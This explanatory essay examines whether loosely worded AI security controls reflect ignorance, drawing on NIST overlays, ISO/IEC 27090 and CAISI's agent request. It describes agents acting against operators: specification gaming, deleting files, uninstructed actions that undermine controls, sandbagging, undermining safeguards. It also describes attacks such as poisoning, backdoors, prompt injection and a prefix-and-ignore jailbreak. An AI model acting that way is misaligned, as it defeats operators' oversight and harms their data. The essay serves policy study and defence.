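# Broad and Loosely Worded Security Controls for AI Risks That Cannot Be Fully Anticipated

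## What a security control is and how its wording can be loose

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation uses to protect a computer system and the information it holds. Examples include a locked server room, a rule about passwords, and a program that raises an alarm when somebody copies an unusual number of files. Security standards, the published documents that set out controls, have begun to cover AI systems, and they often describe both the danger and the remedy loosely. Critics take this as a sign that the people who build AI systems cannot name what those systems might do. Defenders reply that only broad wording can cover a risk nobody foresaw. The two sides may well mean different kinds of looseness, and it is hard to judge between them without knowing how a control works and which part of it is loose.

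### Catalogues, baselines and overlays

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency that writes technical standards but does not enforce them. Its Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue, or collection, of controls. It runs to 492 pages and sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control and incident response. NIST compares the catalogue to a toolbox, and no organisation needs everything in it.

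Each entry has the same structure. Control AU-4, for example, requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for its audit records, the logs of who did what on a system. The control sentence states this obligation and contains a blank where the organisation writes its own requirements for keeping those records. A discussion below it explains the control's purpose and may give examples, which NIST notes illustrate the control and do not limit it. The entry then lists optional enhancements that make the control stronger or more specific.

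A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls from the catalogue. An organisation rates how much harm would follow if its system lost confidentiality (outsiders read the data), integrity (somebody alters the data improperly) or availability (the system is down when people need it). The highest of the three ratings decides whether the low, moderate or high baseline applies. The organisation then tailors the selection by adding controls, filling in blanks and dropping controls that do not fit, recording a reason for each one dropped. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including hostile insiders and advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who remain in a network for a long time). NIST knows these threats well and expects organisations that face them to add further controls. A gap in a baseline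 is therefore weak evidence that its drafters failed to foresee a threat.

An overlay adapts controls to one technology, sector or threat, and applies to many systems. Agencies, industry groups and other communities can write their own, and they can choose how general to make them. According to NIST, some overlays are very specific about hardware and software, while others are more abstract so that they fit a larger class of systems.

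NIST is now writing voluntary overlays for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five, which cover generative AI, predictive AI (systems that forecast from past data, such as software that ranks job applicants), single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) records the project's change of name in October 2026, which followed an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST had planned a full public draft of the first overlay by the middle of 2026, but in October the newest draft on its project page was still an outline from January.

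That outline covers predictive AI, and it shows how little a control's wording may change when the control is applied to AI. NIST (2026) worked through eleven sample controls. It reworded none of the requirements, proposed a value for a blank in one control, and added discussion to all eleven. The binding requirements keep the catalogue's general wording, and the added discussion addresses AI.

Several groups work with the wording of each control. A task force from the civil, defence and intelligence agencies drafted the catalogue, and changes go through public review. The most recent release, in August 2025, added three controls and enhancements and revised one. System owners and administrators implement the controls. The 2020 revision left them more room than before, because NIST removed any mention of who or what has to satisfy each control in order to focus on outcomes. Assessors then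 test whether the organisation has implemented a control correctly and whether it operates as intended and produces the desired result. On that basis, a senior official called the authorising official decides whether the system may run and accepts the remaining risk.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a circular from the White House's Office of Management and Budget require a minimum set of controls for federal systems, including those that contractors run for an agency. Private firms may choose whether to adopt the catalogue, unless a contract or another law requires them to. Most people who have to apply a control never meet the people who wrote it, so they rely heavily on its wording.

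### Five kinds of looseness

People call wording loose for at least five reasons. The control sentences in italics below are invented.

Broad wording covers a wide class of cases, but breadth alone does not make a control ambiguous. For example, the control "Log every command that an AI agent runs" covers a practically unlimited number of commands, yet the test of compliance is clear because each command is either in the log or missing from it.

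Vague wording has borderline cases. Under the control "Review unusual model outputs promptly," a review within an hour is prompt and one after a year is not, but competent readers will disagree about three days and about which outputs are "unusual." More facts about the system would not settle these disagreements, because they are about what the words mean.

Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be exact. For example, the control "A person must approve file transfers and messages to outside parties" could require approval for every file transfer or only for those that go outside. An agent that moves files between internal folders without approval breaks the control on the first reading and complies on the second. The drafter presumably meant one of them and could have made that clear by reordering the sentence.

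Open-ended wording adds a catch-all to a list, as in "Screen training data for false labels, duplicate records and other forms of tampering." The control clearly covers the listed items. What else it covers depends on how closely a reader thinks a new case must resemble them.

Finally, a drafter can leave a blank for the organisation to fill in, as in *Retest the model every (number chosen by the organisation) days.* NIST calls this an organisation-defined parameter. A blank is better than vague wording in that everyone can see what is missing, and the control becomes exact once the organisation writes in a number such as 30. The control may still be a bad one, because its wording also allows the organisation to write in 3,000.

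Real controls mix these kinds. The draft AI overlay includes a control on vulnerability scanning, with a blank for how often to scan. NIST proposes to fill the blank with scans at deployment, after "significant" changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation defines. The word "significant" is vague, and the interval is another blank. In the same draft, NIST expects organisations to hold back a model until it meets quality metrics that they define themselves, and suggests that the metrics could include "acceptable levels of trust and reliability".

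An objection to one kind of looseness often doesn't apply to the others. For example, the complaint that nobody can tell whether a firm has complied is a serious objection to "promptly", but it doesn't apply to "every command".

### The risk description and the required measure

A control has a risk description, which covers what might go wrong, and a required measure, which is what the organisation must do about it. Each can be worded loosely or specifically, which gives four combinations. The examples use data poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from.

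| | Exact measure | Vague measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Named risk** | *To prevent data poisoning, train only on files whose digital fingerprints match the approved list.* | *Take appropriate steps against data poisoning.* |
| **Unnamed risk** | *Block all outbound connections except those on the approved list.* | *Maintain adequate safeguards for AI systems.* |

Control SC-7(5) in the catalogue is similar to the rule about outbound connections. It requires organisations to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. The requirement doesn't mention any attack, and it works the same way against a thief, a careless employee or a program that behaves as nobody predicted, provided that the harm needs a connection the organisation has not allowed. Someone still has to judge which connections to allow. NIST explains that the policy allows only connections that are "essential and approved".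 An assessor can look up whether a connection is approved, but people can disagree about whether it is essential.

Another control in the same family, SC-7(10), does the opposite by naming the harm and leaving the method open. It begins "Prevent the exfiltration of information", where exfiltration means the unauthorised transfer of information out of a system. NIST's discussion suggests many techniques, from watching for unusual traffic volumes to looking for data hidden inside harmless-looking files. The control isn't vague in the way that "appropriate steps" is, since a single leak is plainly a failure. But it is difficult for an assessor to judge whether the defences are good enough before anything has leaked. NIST partly addresses this with a second clause that requires exfiltration tests but leaves their frequency blank. The table is therefore a simplification, because a control can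 be strict about the result without specifying how to achieve it.

NIST's draft AI overlay puts the risk and the measure on separate lines. Each sample control ends with codes that refer to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The entry for least privilege, the principle that everyone gets only the access their task needs, has two such codes. Its guidance is to identify and authorise the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines, and it would read the same without the codes. The guidance on system monitoring is partly tied to specific attacks. It calls for automated tools to detect poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker feeds a finished model inputs crafted to make it err. The tools should also detect activity outside the model's established parameters, which doesn't require knowing what the attack is.

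A control can therefore describe a risk in little detail and still impose a substantial obligation. Whether it names an attack affects only the risk description, so a reader still has to check what the control requires.

### Three degrees of not knowing

"Unforeseen" is a slippery word too, because drafters can be ignorant to very different extents.

The mildest case is a new variant of a known attack. For example, an attacker who has been planting false records in a training set might spread them more thinly so that the filter misses them. The control's wording already covers this, so only the filter needs to change.

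A new technique that belongs to a known class of attack is a greater surprise. One example is hiding commands in the data that a predictive model takes in. In its draft overlay, NIST compares detecting these commands to detecting SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. A control that names the class can cover the new technique, as long as the drafter did not define the class by the techniques already known.

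A risk is unforeseen in the full sense when nobody has yet described even the class it belongs to. In its 2020 glossary, NIST defined malicious code as software or firmware intended to carry out an unauthorised process. Two years later, security researchers described prompt injection, in which ordinary sentences in a web page or an email steer the language model that reads them. Such sentences are not software or firmware in any usual sense, so a control against malicious code covers prompt injection only if the reader stretches the definition. Prompt injection could also fairly be called a new instance of the older class of injection attacks, because the border between a new instance and a new class is itself vague.

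A control's success against fifty variants of one attack is little evidence of how it would handle a class of attack that no one has listed. NIST builds the AI overlays by matching the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. Any protection the overlays give against undescribed classes therefore has to come from measures that don't depend on knowing the attack, such as denial by default.

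### What makes wording effective

NIST explains effectiveness in two ways. In the catalogue's introduction, it concerns whether an organisation has implemented a control correctly, and whether the control operates as intended and produces the desired outcome in meeting the stated requirements. In the glossary, it is a measure of whether the control helps to reduce risk. A control can be effective in the first sense but much less so in the second. For example, an organisation that writes 3,000 days into the blank and retests its model on day 3,000 has met the completed requirement but reduced very little risk.

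Wording has to do more than a device or a procedure to count as effective. It has to lead organisations to take measures that prevent or limit harm, an assessor has to be able to check those measures, and the wording has to still apply when something new happens, whether that is a new variant, a new instance or a whole new class.

These demands conflict even in the simple examples. *Take appropriate steps against data poisoning* will still apply to new poisoning techniques, but it gives an assessor almost nothing to check. The fingerprint rule is easy to check, but it fails if somebody poisoned a file before it got onto the approved list. Blocking outbound connections is also checkable, and it limits even harms that nobody has described, but only those that require an outbound connection. For example, one of the two uses in NIST's draft overlay is a model that screens job applicants and learns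 from the results of interviews and hires. If poisoned data has taught that model to reject good candidates, it can keep doing so with every outbound connection blocked.

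## The claim that vague risk descriptions reflect what designers cannot name

Some critics of AI security standards suspect that the drafters wrote loosely because they did not know what they were guarding against. Nobody seems to have published the complete argument, but Gary Hinson, a security consultant who runs the website ISO27001security, Vince Berk, a partner at Apprentis Ventures, and David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, have each expressed only part of it. The complete argument has three premises and a conclusion.

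1. Drafters build a security control against a risk that they have described.
2. The designers of AI systems cannot describe some of those systems' behaviour in advance.
3. When drafters have to cover behaviour that nobody can describe, they write vaguely.
4. Conclusion: vague wording in an AI control records the drafters' ignorance and does not protect anyone.

The conclusion claims both that loose wording reflects drafters' ignorance of a risk and that it protects against that risk, but either could be true without the other. Drafters who know nothing about a new attack may still write a control that stops it, as a rule denying all unapproved network connections sometimes will. Drafters who understand a risk may write "take appropriate steps" because they cannot agree on which steps. Whether loose wording protects anyone depends largely on how organisations, assessors and courts later apply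 it. Evidence about the drafters' ignorance would come from the documents and how they were written.

### Whether a control needs a described risk

NIST starts from described risks when it builds its AI overlays. The project grew out of a workshop where participants asked for implementation guidance, and NIST published a concept paper in August 2025. The accompanying notice, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, describes overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls. A month later, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained the method in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*. An organisation identifies how it uses AI, assesses the risks of that use, selects and tailors controls for those risks, and looks for gaps in its existing controls.

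Their worked example was model poisoning, which they described as intentionally corrupting an AI model to make it behave incorrectly, introduce biases, create hidden backdoors or degrade its performance. They then listed eleven controls from the catalogue that might help, including least privilege, input validation and supply chain checks.

But NIST had written those controls for information systems in general, and Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any other software. The people who drafted the least-privilege control did not need a description of model poisoning, because limiting who can change a file also limits who can corrupt a model. The premise that drafters build a control against a described risk fairly describes how NIST chooses controls for an overlay, but many of those controls also work against risks their drafters never described.

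Hinson makes a related point in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, his page on a new international standard about threats to AI systems. He worries that the standard's focus on detecting attacks implies that controls cannot respond to undetected ones. That may be true of active responses, such as disconnecting an intruder, but he does not think it is true of passive, general-purpose controls.

Manheim (2023) offers better support for the premise, although his argument is about failures in general and not only attacks. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* starts from verification, the engineering step of checking that a system meets its requirements. Such a check makes sense only if the system could fail it. For example, a metal rod might be rated for a certain load, duration and temperature range, and it fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Language models have no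 comparable specification, and people keep finding new classes of failure in them. Testers can check a model for many known failures, but Manheim argued that without a standard for what the model must and must not do, such checks are meaningless as evidence of safety.

One commenter on Manheim's post objected that a car with a given rod is equally safe whether or not anyone has published a standard for the rod. Another argued that people can recognise some dangerous behaviour, so if testers try hard to make GPT-4 do something dangerous and fail, that is evidence that it is difficult. Manheim replied that he was concerned with what people may claim, and that anyone who can recognise unsafe behaviour already has some idea of what failure would be. He suggested narrowing the title to the claim that nobody can call a system safe in some respect unless it makes sense to call it unsafe in that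 respect.

In the same exchange he wrote that "a vague description allows for a vague idea of safety", and called this far better than the situation at the time. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that vague wording protects nobody.

Manheim's requirement is also easier to meet than it looks. An organisation that blocks unapproved connections can say exactly what would count as a failure, an unapproved connection getting through, without naming any attack. It can then claim only that the model behind the firewall cannot reach certain machines, not that the model is safe. His argument is therefore a strong objection to vague required measures, such as "maintain adequate safeguards", but a much weaker one to vague risk descriptions.

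### Behaviour that designers cannot predict

The best support for the claim that designers cannot describe some AI behaviour is the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, published in January 2026. It concerns AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with real effects, sometimes with little or no human oversight. CAISI divides the new risks into three classes. One covers attacks on a model through hostile inputs or poisoned training data. Another covers models in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor.

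CAISI words the remaining class very differently. This class covers "uncompromised models", which nobody has attacked or tampered with but which may still endanger a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The examples are specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, and models that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

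CAISI names a method and implies an attacker when it describes the attacks, but for uncompromised models it names the kinds of damage and two general causes, so a reader learns almost nothing about what the agent might do. For example, an agent might delete a company's files because somebody told it to free up disk space and an empty disk has the most free space. CAISI's description covers this case, along with almost anything else that makes the data unavailable. This is the sort of wording the critics have in mind.

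CAISI also asked how the threats were likely to evolve and which methods could help developers anticipate them. An agency with a full description of the risks would have less need to ask. But any request for information contains questions, so these are weak evidence that CAISI could not fully describe the risks.

Commenting on the overlay concept paper in CSO Online's *NIST's attempts to secure AI yield many questions, no answers* (August 2025), Berk said that standards typically form after people have gathered a lot of experience and begun to agree on an approach, and that AI security was very far from that point. He added that "every day, new cases are discovered that were unanticipated". If he is right, NIST was writing too early, and the problem can be fixed as experience accumulates. He also said that CIS or OWASP, two non-profit groups that publish practical security advice, would be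 a better source of such controls for now, so he presumably thought that useful controls could already be written.

By October 2026, three US agencies had a more exact description of agents that misbehave without an attacker. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition therefore covers an agent that makes an unauthorised payment on its own initiative, but not one that obeys a malicious web page.

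No list of uninstructed actions could be complete, but the definition doesn't need one, because a reader can compare what the agent did with what somebody told it to do. Some cases are still borderline, because the agencies used the word "significant" and count implicit policies as well as explicit ones. But designers may be able to say what would make any uninstructed action an incident even when they can't predict which one an agent will take. The critics' argument doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

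### Leaving a risk out

Drafters who cannot describe a risk can leave it out instead of writing vaguely about it. ISO/IEC 27090, for example, describes some risks exactly but has large gaps. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this guidance on attacks against AI systems in October 2026, after a committee had worked on it since 2022. ISO27001security counts at least a dozen attacks in the standard, including data poisoning, model theft, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Each gets about a page on what the attack is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it.

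Hinson's main complaint is that this is too narrow. The committee concentrated on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregarded design flaws, bugs, power problems and insiders. In ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from shortly before publication, he adds that the standard does not adequately cover harm to anyone other than the organisation that owns the system. Ignorance cannot explain most of these gaps, since people worried about bugs and dishonest employees long before they worried about language models. Hinson writes that people had predicted at least some of the recent developments in AI, and that he is not sure why the committee kept to so few threats.

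He had a similar reaction to ISO/IEC 27091, a companion standard on privacy that was still a draft in December 2025. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes the standard's scope as "rather academic and constrained". He does expect both surprising and anticipated incidents while organisations gain experience with AI, which is about as close as he comes to saying that designers cannot foresee what their systems will do.

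Hinson has also complained about unclear words, but his complaint was about the drafts of ISO/IEC 27090. On an earlier version of his ISO27001security page about the standard, he asked whether "threats" meant risks, attackers, incidents or something else, and whether "security failures" were vulnerabilities, failed controls, events or incidents. Hinson could list the possible meanings himself, so the committee only had to choose among them. A 2024 summary of the project referred to "security threats and failures". The published title has "threats and compromises" instead, and the complaint no longer appears on Hinson's updated page. If the committee did fix the problem, it could do so by editing, without learning anything new about AI.

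Ignorance may therefore not show in a standard's wording. A standard that describes twelve risks precisely and omits a thirteenth seems to reflect more knowledge than one that adds "and other harmful behaviour" to the same list, although the drafters of the second at least suspected that they had missed something.

NIST is considering a catch-all of this kind. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a possible new part of its incident guidance would address "misuse, malfunction, or other unintended actions". In the report behind the plan, NIST warns that incident-response procedures for conventional software may be incomplete for AI. The loose wording does reflect missing knowledge here, but NIST knows about the gap and has chosen open-ended wording to allow for it.

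### Other causes of vague wording

A vaguely worded control does not show that its drafters failed to understand the risk, even if they always write vaguely about risks they don't understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catalogue contains 100 controls and its drafters do not understand the risks behind 20 of them. They word all 20 vaguely, and they also word 40 of the other 80 vaguely for other reasons. A vague control picked at random then has a 20 in 60 chance, or one in three, of addressing a risk the drafters did not understand. Inferring ignorance from vague wording is reliable only if drafters seldom write vaguely about risks they understand, but they have several reasons to write vaguely about those risks too.

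Vague wording may also come from the need for agreement. According to ISO27001security, members sent in over 100 pages of comments when ISO/IEC 27090 was at the committee stage. In a blog post, Hinson blames ISO's slowness on the effort of aligning everyone involved, and says a standard takes three years or more to produce, in a field that changes daily. People who disagree about whether a firm should retest a model every week or every year can all accept "regularly". This explanation is plausible, but Hinson's evidence concerns delay, and he doesn't identify a sentence that the committee made vague to reach agreement.

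Drafters may also want one text to fit many readers and last for many years. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI but does not define "AI". Lawyers have offered two explanations. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* attributes the omission to the evolving nature of the field. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* calls it deliberate and says that NIST wanted to cover language models, recommendation engines, agents and mixtures of these. Under either explanation, NIST could have defined the term narrowly, but it seems to have left it open so that the profile would not go out of date or exclude anybody.

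Overlays face the same pressure. NIST's page of use cases describes AI agents as working "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Both "limited" and "complex" have borderline cases, which helps NIST address readers who run everything from travel-booking assistants to automated factories. According to an older edition of NIST's catalogue, reproduced in *overlay template*, the more specific overlays typically come from organisations with authority over system owners and the settings in which the systems operate. NIST has no such authority over private firms, so it has to write for systems that it cannot inspect.

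Some loose wording also predates the AI guidance. NIST adds that guidance to existing controls, so the overlays inherit phrases that its drafters wrote for other technology. Two commentators in the CSO Online article, Aaron Perkins and Janet Worthington, approve of this approach because organisations already know how to work with the catalogue. A third, Erik Avakian, welcomes the project but fears that it won't go deep enough into attacks unique to AI, and asks for more detail.

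Industry preference is another possible cause, and the replies to CAISI's request offer some evidence about it. Writing for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 substantive replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The table shows some of the requests they report.

| Request | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, risk-based guidance that does not prescribe methods | Trade associations, including CTA, CCIA, CTIA, USTelecom, BSA, TechNet and ITI |
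| At least one layer of enforcement outside the model that follows fixed rules | Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike |
| Isolation of agents in virtual machines, because containers share the core of the host's operating system | Cognition AI |
| Tests of reliability, with 99.9% to 99.999% needed for critical infrastructure | Researchers at Princeton |
| A new definition of "incident", because the federal ones do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm | Anthropic and Microsoft |
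| Guidance that does not assume the resources of a very large company | ACT, an association of app developers |

Trade associations did ask for room to choose their own methods, but a control can be non-prescriptive without being vague. The catalogue's control against exfiltration leaves the method open, yet any leak plainly violates it. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks to agents, and ITI and USTelecom are listed under both positions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's own account of the replies, reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles need adapting. Commenters also wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, which they would be unlikely to request if industry simply wanted vague text.

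The firms that asked for exact measures had their own interests. Some sell the relevant products, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a company whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam also expect a voluntary NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence lawsuits, government purchasing and insurance. A firm that expects to be judged by that benchmark in court has a reason to prefer wording it can argue about.

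CAISI published its sentence about uncompromised models in January 2026 and received these comments in March, so the comments cannot have shaped the sentence. Trade associations may well have said the same things to NIST earlier, but the filings are evidence only of what the associations want.

Finally, a word can become unclear because a politician changed it. NIST renamed its overlay project on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". The order (printed in full in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*) gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities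 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A program that sorts job applications therefore counts as Super Intelligence under the order, although it is far from what developers typically mean by the word.

The name became ambiguous overnight, although nobody's knowledge of the risks had changed. NIST left its earlier documents unaltered, so a project page about "SI systems" now links to a draft about "AI systems". Giella found both terms on other departments' websites too. The order also told the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, so the meaning may change again.

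### Evidence that would separate ignorance from other causes

If vague passages reflect ignorance, drafters should write precisely about familiar risks and vaguely about unfamiliar ones. CAISI's request fits this pattern, since it is specific about poisoning and backdoors and much less so about uncompromised models. NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI fits it badly, because it tells organisations to scan for vulnerabilities after "significant" changes, even though vulnerability scanning is one of the most familiar practices in computer security. The fairest test would compare passages on old and new risks from the same document, because the committee and audience would be the same for both.

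It also matters whether somebody else had already described the behaviour precisely when the drafters wrote. If so, they could have borrowed the description, and a vague passage would need another explanation, such as their not having read it. Hinson's remark that people had predicted some of the developments missing from ISO/IEC 27090 is evidence of this sort, though he gives few details.

Drafting records could show more clearly why a control is vague. Suppose that an early draft required a test every 30 days, several firms objected, and the final version required tests "at appropriate intervals". The drafters knew how to be exact, and compromise would explain the change. If every draft had the same vague phrase and no comment proposed anything better, it would be more likely that the drafters didn't know how to be more specific. Researchers can study this at NIST, which publishes drafts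 and invites comments on them. ISO committees do much of their work in private, so outsiders usually have to rely on people like Hinson.

Pillitteri and Vassilev of NIST acknowledge that AI security guidelines are "often very high-level" and say that organisations need guidelines that people can assess consistently. They list rapidly changing threats as a separate problem. This suggests that NIST attributes at least part of this generality to unfinished work that more detail would fix, rather than to the limits of what anyone knows. But an agency has some reason to present its own gaps this way, so its explanation shouldn't settle the matter.

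Wording that is vague for lack of knowledge should become more exact as people learn more. In January 2026, CAISI wrote about uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing definitions of an incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October, the three agencies published their definition of an incident, based on uninstructed actions. This sequence looks like people learning how to describe a risk, and it is probably the best evidence that ignorance explained some of the January wording. It isn't conclusive, because the January and October documents had different purposes. CAISI was inviting comments on a wide subject, whereas a definition of an incident has to help staff decide whether one has happened.

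NIST's overlay for agents should provide a better test, since its drafters will have to turn the risk from uncompromised models into controls. It is planned as the last volume in the series, which NIST intends to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. The drafters will be able to use the October definition, so if they still write only about "misaligned objectives", it will be hard to argue that nobody knew how to be more exact.

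## Why a list of AI risks stays incomplete

More exact descriptions help only with risks that somebody has noticed. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) contains a mathematical proof from which Apostol Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. An adversarial prompt is an input written to make the system break its rules, and guardrails are the filters, policies and monitoring meant to prevent that. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST and one of the two people who explained the agency's AI overlays in 2025. He released a preprint in December 2025 and later published the paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. NIST announced the proof in June 2026.

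If he is right, anyone who tries to protect an AI system by listing the attacks on it will always miss some. But the mathematics supports only a weaker claim, and it concerns prompts, not the text of standards.

### The theorem and its proof

In the preprint, Vassilev defines alignment narrowly, calling a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. A system is secure if it withstands attacks meant to force it out of alignment. No universal definition of bad information exists, so each organisation writes its own policy about what to block. Vassilev uses the term "checkers" for the guardrails that enforce this policy. Formally, a checker C(T, p) takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof the checker can verify.

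The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Vassilev begins by showing that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts. Suppose one forbidden prompt were the longest. An attacker could put a harmless question about the weather in front of it, add an instruction to ignore that question, and get a longer prompt that asks for the same forbidden thing. So there is no longest forbidden prompt. The main proof then has five steps.

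1. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
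4. For a large n, this search program is much shorter than n bits, because n appears in it only once and takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits (an invented figure), the whole program has 50,020.
5. Suppose the search did output a prompt. A program of 50,020 bits would then have produced something that, according to a proof the checker accepted, needs more than a million. A checker accepts only true statements, so this cannot happen. The search never ends, and the checker never accepts a proof of T for any prompt, although T is true of infinitely many.

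A more sophisticated checker does not escape the argument. Its code makes the search program longer, but one can always choose a larger n.

The true statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs. Vassilev's example of a statement that a checker might have to verify is different: that a certain prompt is adversarial and unacceptable. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without any information about the shortest program that outputs the request. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore needs a further step, which the preprint doesn't supply. Taken literally, the conclusion is also false for some useless guardrails, such as a finite filter that blocks every prompt. The search program also has to be able to list the forbidden prompts, which is close to what a perfect filter would have to do.

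Real systems accept prompts only up to a maximum length, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A complete list of the forbidden ones therefore exists in principle, but there are not enough resources on Earth to test every string that would fit in the window. Vassilev has a second theorem for finitely many prompts, with nearly the same proof. He considers two cases, one where short programs can produce all the forbidden prompts and one where they can produce only some. If they can produce all of them, T is false, and the checker is right to reject it.

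Vassilev's conclusion is probably still right about any chatbot that people would want to use, but his informal argument supports it better than the theorem does. Guardrails have to interpret prompts, and ordinary language is full of ambiguity. His example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history, an academic topic or a request for attack instructions. He also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. That result is good evidence about the guardrails that existed in 2025, but not about every possible guardrail.

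*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on a related result, Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. But an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program, designed to be easy to check, never does a certain thing.

### From prompts to the text of standards

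Applying Vassilev's result to security standards is an inference. He suggests that his approach may carry over to other fields where technical constraints enforce a compliance policy, such as self-managing networks. A filter only runs its program, but a control in a standard is addressed to people, so an assessor who meets a new case can ask what the control was for and decide that it applies.

The inference is still reasonable for a control that lists attacks. If attackers can keep rephrasing a forbidden request, they can presumably keep finding attacks that are not on the list. A broadly worded control can cover unlisted attacks, but it has the same problem once someone has to carry it out. Suppose a standard requires firms to "prevent all harmful outputs", and one firm installs a filter with 400 rules. An attacker then finds a prompt that none of the rules catches. The standard covers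 this prompt, so the firm has arguably broken it, but the harmful output still got out.

The sentence would have protected someone only if it had made the firm look for the missing rule before the attacker did. This is close to what Vassilev recommends. According to NIST, he wants red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Developers should keep updating their guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have, though he doesn't expect these measures to stop every attack.

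Some measures avoid the problem because they don't depend on recognising the prompt. Vassilev's results apply only to systems containing undesirable information that a prompt could extract. If a company leaves its customer records out of a chatbot's training data and gives it no access to them, no prompt can extract the records.

Denial by default doesn't require a list of everything that could happen. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) overlooks this option. It argues that people use AI precisely where nobody can list the cases in advance, and concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. That conclusion follows only if safety requires such a list.

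### What OpenAI listed in 2025

Lists also stay incomplete because somebody has to decide what belongs on them. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous capabilities to prepare for. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Nobody can measure a risk before someone has described it, so these criteria exclude unforeseen risks.

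In April 2025, three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others on a second list for further research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for these five, so listing a risk did not mean that anyone yet knew what to look for.

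OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also contains a broad clause for models that reach a Critical capability threshold while under development. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A capability is Critical if it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The clause therefore covers harms that OpenAI could not describe, but only from capabilities that it had already listed.

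### The AI Security Institute's test in July 2026

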